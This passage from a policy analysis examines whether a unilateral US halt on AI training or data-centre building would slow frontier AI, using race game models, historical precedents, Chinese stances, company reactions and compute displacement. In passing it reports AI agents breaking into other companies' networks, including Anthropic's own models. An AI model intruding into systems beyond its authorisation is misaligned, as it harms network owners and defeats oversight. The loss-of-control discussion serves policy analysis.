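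Alexander believes Chinese leaders accept having models that are a year or two behind and plan to put AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States. If the plan works, a few months' lead in the best models matters less than how widely each country uses AI. A training halt would then do little to weaken a country's position. A construction freeze would weaken it by more than the effect on its best models alone, because the freeze would also limit how many copies of a model can run.

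### When the halting country is not in front

Neither Britain nor any member of the European Union has a lead over the United States or China to lose. According to Federal Reserve figures, all countries other than those two together have about 12% of high-end AI compute. If Britain halted training, it would lose part of its own industry but barely slow frontier development, since American developers could carry on. The halt would have almost no effect on the gap between the United States and China.

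The Netherlands is an exception because of ASML. If the Dutch government stopped the company from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to anyone, chip factories everywhere would be hard to expand, and compute would eventually grow more slowly in every country. This export ban would slow frontier AI far more than a halt on Dutch computing, even one that closed every data centre in the Netherlands.

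If China stopped training for six months while American developers continued, its lag would grow from six months to 12. It would probably make up some of that quickly, because followers can buy last year's training data cheaply and distil models built during the halt. The better American defences against distillation work, the slower that recovery would be.

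## Would rival states stop, wait or speed up?

The estimates of America's lead assume a fixed pace for China, either full speed or some fraction of it. But the Chinese government would choose how to respond to an American halt, depending on what it wants and fears. Game theory can show which fears would lead it to stop and which to carry on. There are also a few historical cases of countries giving up something dangerous before their rivals did.

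### Racing and pausing as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A country scores 1 if it builds the system first and keeps control of it, and −1 if its rival does. If whoever builds it loses control, both countries score −9. If nobody builds it, both score 0. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. One country's expected score then depends on how likely the builder is to lose control:

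| What happens | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| It pauses, its rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get −0.45 each, although both would prefer 0. At 20%, it is a stag hunt, also called a trust game, and each country does best by doing whatever it expects its rival to do.

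The game changes from one to the other at the point where racing against a paused rival is worth nothing:

chance of losing control at the switch = 1 ÷ (1 + badness of catastrophe ÷ value of winning)

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher who thinks people call the race a prisoner's dilemma far too readily, describes a game in which a state whose rival has stopped does better to stop too if the risk of catastrophe from racing is high enough. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory has more reason to fear pausing alone, but no extra reason to race against a China that has really stopped.

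A reader of the essay raised the good objection that leaders, not countries, make the decision. A ruler who hopes superintelligence will let him live for centuries may value winning almost as much as he fears catastrophe.

In this game, China would follow an American halt at 20% but not at 5%. Pausing while the rival races is the worst result in both columns, so the United States would gain by stopping first only if its halt changed what China did.

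### What earlier models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first widely used model of an AI race. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution finishes first, and its level of precaution is the chance that its system is safe.

In a model of two competing teams, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a precaution level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance rises to 80%. If there are two teams and each considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chance falls to zero.

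The danger rises to two-thirds if the two teams learn how capable they both are, because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates a verified pause, since inspectors who check that both sides have stopped may also reveal how close their capabilities are.

No team can leave the race in this model. But if a US halt took every American developer out of the race, Chinese developers would have fewer competitors and could take more care with less risk of losing. That is a reason to expect some of them to slow down, though they would still compete with one another.

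*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. It starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care mainly about their own survival. An American project would then threaten China's existence, and China would have reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous, and whoever did control it could overpower American democracy.

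A rival that still hopes to win the AI race has less reason to attack, so preserving a long American lead makes an attack more likely. A halt would reduce that danger while it lasted.

Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification is harder to accept. They expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI, but both currently use the same kind of chips.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has published two models. In one, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country can develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace but cannot stop. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival is more likely to finish first. If that extra chance, multiplied by the benefit of finishing first, is greater than the harm acceleration does to both countries, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.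 If the harm is greater, both countries can settle on caution.

For example, suppose finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%. The temptation to accelerate is 20% of the difference of 8, or 1.6. A shared loss of 1 creates a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared loss of 2 allows cooperation.

In this model, a country gains nothing by being cautious alone, because both countries suffer the full shared harm if either one accelerates, even if the cautious one finishes first. That assumption is reasonable for a weapon that anyone might release during the race, but less so if the danger comes mainly from the system that wins.

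Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each period until someone succeeds. With a cost of 1 in the example, the countries stay cautious only if they get some other reward for it, such as better returns from ordinary AI products in the meantime. That reward has to be worth at least 0.6 a period if the chance of success is 50% a period, but less than 0.07 is enough if the chance is 10%. Restraint is therefore easier to arrange while both governments think success is far off, which favours starting early.

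Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He adds sabotage to the choices, and in a single round the United States and China sabotage each other even though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the chance of a first strike all worsen the outcome. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when he adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control.

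Some strategists hope that the fear of sabotage will prevent an AI race, much as the fear of retaliation prevents nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, objects that the threat of sabotage isn't credible without nuclear weapons. If so, an American government that halted frontier AI computing could not count on sabotage to hold China back.

### When a state would pause alone

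*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a state might pause out of self-interest while its rival races, which the other models rule out. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but its mathematics is simple enough to check. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

A state scores 1 if it wins safely. If its rival wins safely, it scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore scores nothing when W = 1 and as much as the winner when W = 0. If the winner loses control, both states score −C, so C measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with the benefit of winning safely.

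Each state also chooses a level of safety, s. Pausing means s = 1, so the system is certain to be safe if that state wins. Racing means s = 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

The remaining two quantities are the capability gap and the uncertainty about what building superintelligence will take. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

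chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ uncertainty))

which is 50% when the gap is zero. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = (1 − s) ÷ uncertainty. With an uncertainty of 0.2, B is 0.75, so racing roughly doubles a state's odds.

A state is better off pausing, even though its rival races, if

C > [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

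If the rival is pausing too, a lower cost is enough:

C > [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

In both formulas, the rival's chance is the one it would have if both states made the same choice. With W = 1, the thresholds are:

| The state's own chance of winning | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
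| 70% (leader) | C above 0.1 | C above 0.9 |
| 30% (follower) | C above 1.5 | C above 3.4 |

The leader has the lowest thresholds because it can give up some speed and still probably win. The follower has the highest, since racing is its best hope of overtaking.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise, both race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

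At parity, the states are in Preemption when C is below about 0.8, in Trust when it is between about 0.8 and 2.2, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher. With a 70% leader, there is no Trust region at these settings. Both states race when C is below about 0.9, and both pause when it is above about 1.5. Between those values, the leader stops because it fears catastrophe more than defeat, while the follower races because it sees a chance to win. Opponents of a unilateral halt predict this outcome, although here the leader knows what its rival will do and still prefers to stop.

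The thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers. Halving the uncertainty to 0.1 raises the cost at which a state at parity would pause alone from 2.2 to 8.9, because a small gain in speed then almost decides the race. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers that threshold from 2.2 to 1.2. A government that wanted its rival to stop could therefore promise to share the benefits of winning, if the rival would believe it.

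In practice, the outcome depends on how large leaders think C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates are rising, citing open letters, polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This evidence is weaker than it looks because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the polls surveyed Americans, while China's reaction to an American halt would depend on what Chinese leaders fear.

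### A pause that can still win

A state that pauses can still win in this model. At parity, it beats a racing rival about 32% of the time, and a 70% leader that pauses alone wins about 52% of the time. "Pausing" here is therefore closer to developing AI with every possible precaution than to the training halt that Sanders and Casar propose.

If a halted country could not win at all (W = 1), it would face a 15% chance of catastrophe from its rival and gain nothing. Racing would carry the same risk but give it a chance of winning. It would therefore be better to race however large C was, and no country would halt alone merely to protect itself.

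A rival could still join a real halt, but it would need a stronger reason, because it would be certain to finish first if it raced against a halted leader. With the same scores, it would join only if C were above about 3.7, compared with 1.5 in the original model.

Another oddity is that the model ties the speed a state gains by racing to the danger it accepts. If racing carried only a 1% risk, a state at parity would pause alone once C exceeded about 1.5, a lower threshold than at 15%, because pausing would barely slow it. In reality, a state that halts training loses the same amount of progress however dangerous the models are.

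The countries in the game also choose only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that, in a longer game, a state would pause until it had more to gain from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work. That describes a temporary halt fairly well. A country with a lead can stop, work on safety and restart in time to win, so its chances of winning lie somewhere between zero and those of the paused state in the game.

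*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds timing to the analysis. Li Gan, an economist, takes most of his main figures from the AI Futures Project, including the assumption that a rival six months behind would catch up with a halted leader in 12 months. His results therefore illustrate that group's assumptions but do not independently test them.

With those inputs, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and 27% if both do. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner then protects the world. If that is right, pausing alone is almost as good as pausing together, which would be a strong argument for stopping first. But if each country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, a mutual pause of 24 months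 leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% under Gan's assumption.

Gan also finds that two of the AI Futures Project's proposals, the ceiling on risk and the delay before companies can use new models for AI research, make the leader's own programme safer but raise the risk to the world if the rival keeps racing. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, when the rival can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly, so this cruder option may suit a country acting alone better than the one the group prefers.

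Gan uses a separate game to examine what might stop a rival from cheating on a mutual pause. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other catches it in time and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, provided that the other country really would restart.

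### Four earlier cases of unilateral restraint

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who defected that year, said his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

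The American renunciation of germ weapons in 1969 is the most discouraging precedent for a unilateral halt, because it was sincere, yet the Soviet Union disbelieved it and expanded its own programme. But American security barely suffered, since the United States had nuclear weapons and thought germ weapons were of little military use. Frontier AI is useful to armies and very profitable, so giving it up would be a greater sacrifice and might do more to convince a rival. A large data centre is also much harder to hide than a laboratory.

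The Soviet Union stopped first, in August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused. It said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, and it suspected that the Soviet Union had already finished the tests it wanted. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

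The halt still helped to show that inspection was possible, because in 1986 the Soviet government let American scientists install seismic instruments near its main test site. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and this time Congress imposed one on American tests the following year. The offer was much the same, but the Cold War had ended and, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the two countries minded each other's success less.

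The comparison with nuclear test bans makes a pause on AI training look easier than it would be. A pause would be harder to verify, because seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from another continent, but nothing similar detects a training run. It could also erase the American lead within months, whereas a country that stops nuclear testing keeps its existing warheads and loses ground slowly.

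In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred the commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, which separates plutonium that could be used in bombs. He hoped that other countries, allies as much as enemies, would follow. France and Britain expanded their reprocessing industries instead, and Japan started up a plant the same year. Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but American companies did not resume reprocessing, because fresh uranium was cheap.

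Other countries kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after the United States stopped because they wanted secure fuel supplies. Chinese companies likewise have commercial reasons to build AI that an American halt would not remove. The American reprocessing industry did not recover, but that is a poor guide to what would happen after an AI pause, because reprocessing was hardly worth restarting, while AI companies would return to training as soon as the law allowed.

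The most recent case began in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause allowed some exceptions and did not apply to work that other governments or private donors paid for. No other major funder adopted a matching pause. The US pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for proposals of this kind.

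The virology pause is the closest precedent to the Sanders–Casar bill in design, because both stop the work until the government has a review process. Virologists were not competing for military dominance, so the pause is weak evidence of how China would respond. It is better evidence of how long a review process might take to produce. Officials took just over three years to produce one for a small field of research, while in Gan's model a halted leader has one year before its rival catches up.

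No rival in the four cases promptly stopped in return. There is also little sign that restraint made rivals speed up, except possibly in the Soviet biological programme, which had causes of its own. Rivals mostly carried on as planned. Four well-known cases are a small and uneven sample, but a government that halted first should probably expect its rivals to carry on with their plans, at least initially.

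### What Chinese officials and researchers say

No senior Chinese official seems to have promised publicly to match an American halt. China officially favours international rules on AI safety and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions to hold other countries back, a position it set out in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese experts who suspected containment in September were applying that objection to the American debate.

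Leading Chinese scientists are more worried about the technology itself. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 with several Western researchers. It called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. This suggests that Chinese leaders would understand the reason for a halt, but not that they would give up their own programme.

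China also has a military reason to fear American AI. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists define stability as mutual vulnerability. An American system that could defeat China's nuclear deterrent would end that stability. A halt would relieve the fear only if Beijing believed that secret military work had also stopped, so the United States would need to offer inspections with its halt, much as the Soviet Union did in 1986.

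American chip controls make the offer harder to believe. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls and American talk of winning a race have hardened the rivalry and blocked work on common safety rules. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, if it thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. The essay firmly criticizes the controls and says less about what they achieve.

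The American and Chinese governments now talk to each other about AI. Their officials first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met this September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue simply the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

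An incident channel between the United States and China would be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks, because officials could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. Neither country would have to slow AI development to use it. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). As long as that is American policy, the dialogue between the two countries is unlikely to show whether China would stop if the United States did.

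### What other companies did when OpenAI paused

OpenAI's pauses this year gave its competitors the same choice on a smaller scale, and none announced a matching halt in training. Anthropic came closest with the restrictions on cyber evaluations and higher-risk training that it described on 31 August. But it had its own reasons for these, because it had disclosed break-ins by its own models a month earlier. On 1 September it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, as 9to5Mac reported in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026).

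Releases continued after OpenAI's broader pause in September too. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within days (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). In China, DeepSeek had released an experimental model three days after OpenAI announced its August pause. These dates show that competitors did not hold back finished products. They are little evidence of whether any company sped up or slowed down its training, because companies finish most of the work on a model well before they release it.

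Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He thought each company should stop when it had concerns about its own model.

The companies were more willing to copy a less demanding commitment. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping its training, and it doesn't cause the company to lose customers to a competitor.

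Countries might respond differently, since a government can bind all of its companies at once and has more to fear from a military rival than Google has from OpenAI. The company pauses were also poor tests of whether one developer's pause leads others to pause. OpenAI stopped to repair its own safeguards and did not ask others to join. In August it said in advance that the pause would last two weeks, so competitors had little time or reason to respond.

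## Where computing would move, and what happens when a halt ends

Companies that could not build data centres at home would try to build them abroad, a shift usually called displacement. If they succeeded, an American halt would slow AI less than its supporters hope and put more of the world's computing outside American law. A halt can also achieve less than hoped if companies save up enough chips and ideas to make much of the postponed progress at once when it ends.

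### What can move and what can't

Chips on order can move most easily, since the buyer only has to change the delivery address. Plans for new sites can move too, though the company loses what it has spent on land and permits. Customers can stay where they are. A reply from a model in Malaysia takes perhaps a quarter of a second longer to reach Ohio than one from a nearby building, which hardly matters to someone whose agent takes an hour to finish a task.

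Power is much harder to obtain, because a utility can take years to supply one site with the 140 megawatts that 100,000 H100 chips need. Researchers in California can use a foreign cluster remotely, but the cluster needs electricians and technicians who live nearby. Under a construction freeze, companies could keep using the chips they had already installed, so they would gain little by shipping them abroad. A freeze would therefore push the industry's growth abroad but leave most of the existing industry in place.

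During a training halt, developers could keep using their American chips to serve customers, but to continue training they would immediately need foreign chips, which are scarce. All countries besides the United States and China have a combined high-end AI computing capacity about a sixth that of the United States, and other customers presumably use most of it. One or two developers might still rent enough for a frontier training run. Congress could prevent that by applying the ban to American companies wherever they trained.

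### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were straining its power grid. Developers found that they could no longer get permits, but the government did not acknowledge the moratorium until late 2020, according to BeBeez, a business-news site. At the end of 2021, Singapore had about 70 data centres with a combined capacity of just over 1,000 megawatts, Data Centre Magazine (2022) reported.

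Johor, the Malaysian state joined to Singapore by a one-kilometre causeway, had 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021. It now has 1,110, compared with 1,118 in Singapore, according to a survey by the property consultancy Knight Frank in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. Singapore's capacity grew by roughly a tenth over the same period of about five years.

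Some published figures for Johor are much higher because they include data centres that have not been built yet. The Sun's *Singapore-Johor corridor among top three emerging global AI powerhubs* (2025) says the state had passed 1,500 megawatts by 2024. But DC Byte (2024), a data-centre research firm, reached that total only by including sites that were under construction, committed or at an early stage.

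Johor's growth had other causes besides the moratorium. Land and power are cheaper there, demand for AI rose sharply after 2022, and Chinese companies came to rent advanced chips. The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, but it has only 285 megawatts of data centre capacity, according to an estimate in Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore’s data centre investment prospects dim, says report*. Singapore's policy pushed data centres out, but where they went depended largely on conditions in the neighbouring countries.

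Displacement was also slow to begin. Two years into the moratorium, Johor still had almost no data centres. The Sun reports that the state later used fast-track approvals to cut building times to 12 to 14 months. A one-year American freeze might therefore end before most of the foreign data centres it prompted had opened, but a five-year freeze could create a large industry abroad.

Much of what left Singapore was ordinary cloud computing, which companies like to keep close to their users. Training doesn't need to be near users, so it could move much farther than the next state or country, but it needs a lot of power in one place, and dense racks and liquid cooling that many older buildings lack. Johor's newer sites are closer to what training needs, because Malaysia's government has turned away data centres unrelated to AI for about two years, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI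 data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* (2026).

Johor's live capacity could power about 800,000 H100s, or eight clusters of 100,000, if all of it were suitable. But only 0.7% of it was vacant in the Knight Frank survey, which is about 8 megawatts, enough for some 5,500 H100s. The November rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies may have freed more space since then, but a large American developer would still have to wait for new buildings.

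Malaysia's data centre capacity is expected to grow from 1,025 to 2,100 megawatts in a year, according to TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*. Growth may be harder after that. Grid connections now hold up projects in Johor, which rejected up to 30% of new applications in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. Places that take in displaced data centres can also develop the same objections that drove them out elsewhere. Johor has banned the most water-intensive designs, and this year residents held the country's first protests against a data centre, as described in Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

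### Amsterdam, Dublin and the American moratoria

In July 2019, Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres for a year. Amsterdam then allowed up to 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) of further growth by 2030. The pause mainly gave the city time to decide where data centres could go.

Dublin's grid operator in effect stopped offering new connections to data centres, and didn't expect to resume until about 2028. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity use still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because operators with existing connection agreements kept adding servers. The Moratorium Act would allow less of this growth because it covers unfinished sites and upgrades.

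By March, more than 100 American communities had passed data centre moratoria and 12 states were considering them, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026). It is too early to measure how much capacity these moratoria have moved. They are a poor guide to a national freeze because a developer can try the next county, or wait, since many of them last for less time than a data centre takes to build.

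### What the export ban would do

The Moratorium Act's ban on exporting AI hardware would stop much computing from moving abroad, because few countries, if any, have laws like the ones it requires. Malaysia and the Gulf states would not qualify. Europe probably wouldn't either, since the EU does not approve models before release.

A country that did pass such laws could import American chips while construction in the United States was still halted, so American companies would have a strong reason to build in that country. Construction would still move abroad, but to countries with strict rules, which the bill's sponsors would surely prefer to a boom in countries without any.

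The ban would be hard to enforce, and chips already abroad would stay in use. Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan, and many servers are shipped between Asian countries without entering the United States. The Commerce Department would have to cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, as it already does for China. It would also have to monitor sales to nearly every country, and it already struggles to stop smuggling to China.

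Host governments might cooperate at first. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, Malaysia told its data-centre operators not to serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A consultant in Johor said investors had become more selective but had not left. Those rules concerned Chinese access to chips, but the Moratorium Act would stop new chips for everyone in Malaysia, where data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of approved investment in the first nine months of the year.

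Allies would probably resist such a ban, and some could weaken the current controls on China. Those controls depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply the chips, chipmaking machines and fast memory. If these countries lost their own supply of American chips, they might stop helping, and the United States would then lose more of its lead than it would from the freeze alone.

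American chip makers would lose their customers at home and most of those abroad. With less revenue, Nvidia would probably spend less on designing faster chips. People who want to slow AI everywhere may welcome that, but it would also help Huawei catch up.

### Chips and methods that build up during a halt

Compute overhang is computing capacity or better methods that accumulate during a halt and allow a sudden jump when it ends. A construction freeze creates little overhang. Companies keep training, so they use better methods as they find them, while their stock of chips barely grows. When the freeze ends, they still need a year or more to build. They could buy chips in advance and store them, but stored chips lose value quickly and are useless without buildings and power.

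During a training halt, companies keep installing chips to serve customers of their existing models, and researchers keep looking for better methods. Suppose that a company's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold during a one-year halt and methods improve threefold, so that one operation achieves what three did before. The first training run after the halt can then use 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times as much effective computing as the last one before it, without taking longer.

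Without a halt, the company would have reached the same point through several models. If it had released one every three months, each would have been about 1.65 times larger in effect than the one before, and outsiders could have found and fixed problems along the way. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, counts overhangs among the ways restraint can backfire, because a society that has not adapted receives the accumulated progress all at once. The jump also grows quickly with the length of the halt, and would be 56-fold after two years.

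Research would probably not continue at full pace, however. Engineers need chips to try out new methods, and a method that works in a small model often fails in a large one. If progress depends on the logarithm of hardware times methods, the delay that remains after restarting from a one-year halt is

months of delay = 12 × (1 − ln(jump) ÷ ln 7.5)

| During the one-year halt | Hardware | Methods | Jump on restart | Delay that remains |
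|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research at full pace | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.5-fold | none |
| Research at half pace | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.3-fold | 3 months |
| No research | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5-fold | 7 months |
| Research at half pace, slower chip growth | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6-fold | 6 months |
| Research at half pace, construction also frozen | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7-fold | 9 months |

The last row gives the best argument for combining the two halts. A training halt alone may postpone dangerous models by only a few months, and a construction freeze alone lets companies keep training. Together they delay progress for longer and leave a smaller jump when they end. The table somewhat overstates the jump, because the new chips would be serving customers when the halt ended, and a company would lose revenue by moving them all to training.

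### Whether progress would rebound

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano favoured a lasting, global pause that also covered the production of some kinds of hardware, if the world could agree on one. He thought that pausing only large training runs, and only in the West, would have "more ambiguous impacts" on catastrophic risk. He expected that development would catch up faster later, with more hardware, and that some development would move to countries with laxer rules.

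One reader objected that Silicon Valley was already about as lax as anywhere. Christiano answered that any country that did not pause would be laxer than one that did. He expected an American pause to slow AI materially, but he didn't know whether 10%, 50% or 90% of the lost progress would be made up later. A one-year halt would then cause a delay of about 11 months, six months or one month. He was ambivalent partly because he thought a year of pause would be worth much more later. That reason is weaker now that AI agents have broken into other companies' networks.

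Spending on training runs could also rebound after a halt. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a period when developers are still raising this spending from a later one when they already spend as much as they are willing to. In the later period, training compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper. A halt during the earlier period could delay the spending increases until chips were better, so developers would get higher budgets and better chips at the same time. Much of the spending increase has probably happened by now, so this argument is weaker than it was in 2023.

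The main evidence against a large rebound comes from other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by a burst of catch-up growth. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress largely stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When someone put a jet engine in a record-breaking car in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years, then slowed without quite returning to the old trend.

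AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such rebounds are rare. Investors and talented people leave a field when a government halts it, and the people take longer to return than the money. A halt also reduces demand for the field's most important input. Chip makers depend heavily on AI companies as customers, whereas jet-engine makers did not depend on racing drivers.

These reasons apply less well to a one-year American training halt. AI companies would still buy chips to serve customers, and investors would know that China was continuing. A reader of the AI Impacts study also objected, reasonably, that research on the technology itself limits progress in most technologies, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. A partial rebound seems most likely. A commenter on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly thinks progress might catch up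 gradually and only in part.

### How growing compute weakens a mutual pause

If rival states pause together but keep adding chips, cheating gets easier. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months while both countries' models, and the visible gap between them, stay the same. A follower six months behind would then need 12 months of secret training to match the leader if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began two years later. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

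More inspection can make up for the lost time, but it eventually becomes too expensive. If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the rival has w months in which to respond, their chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's game, a 32% chance is enough to deter cheating, so m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w, which is 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years.

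Gan sets each country's cost of monitoring at 27 × m, which rises from 0.86 to 1.80 over those two years. Each country gains 1.5 if both comply instead of racing, so neither would accept a monitoring cost above that. The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would not agree to pause at all if it cost twice as much. Nobody has measured these costs or benefits, so the times only illustrate how the problem develops.

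Gan also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the frozen leader. But in his simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader that never responded to the cheating would still reach the final milestone first after the scheduled restart. The danger is therefore greatest if a country could use a temporary lead immediately, for example to disable its rival's networks.

He suggests faster detection as the pause goes on, or an earlier restart. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, complying would be worth more and the agreement could last 25.5 months. Judging by his equations, it would also help to stop adding chips, because the time needed to catch up would then stop falling.

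The AI Futures Project worries about the same unused compute, which it calls "dry tinder" because it could fuel very rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. For an international pause, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides would lose their chips if the agreement collapsed. It considers this less important for a domestic halt, which would be shorter.

### Restarting in steps

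Singapore ended its moratorium gradually. In 2022 it invited applications for a pilot round, with up to three approvals of 10 to 30 megawatts each, according to w.media's *Singapore Data Centre Moratorium Lifted; What next?*. In May 2024 it announced a plan for at least 300 megawatts more in the near term, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*. There was no sudden building boom, because the government rationed permits and much of the demand had already gone to Johor.

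A government could ration training in a similar way. Christiano suggested limiting how fast effective training compute grows, counting both hardware and methods, so that society would have time to adapt. Suppose a halt has left a 7.5-fold overhang and the law lets effective compute double every three months. Companies would use up the original overhang over about nine months rather than in a single training run. Chips and methods would have improved further by then, so it would take about two years and eight months to return to the old trend.

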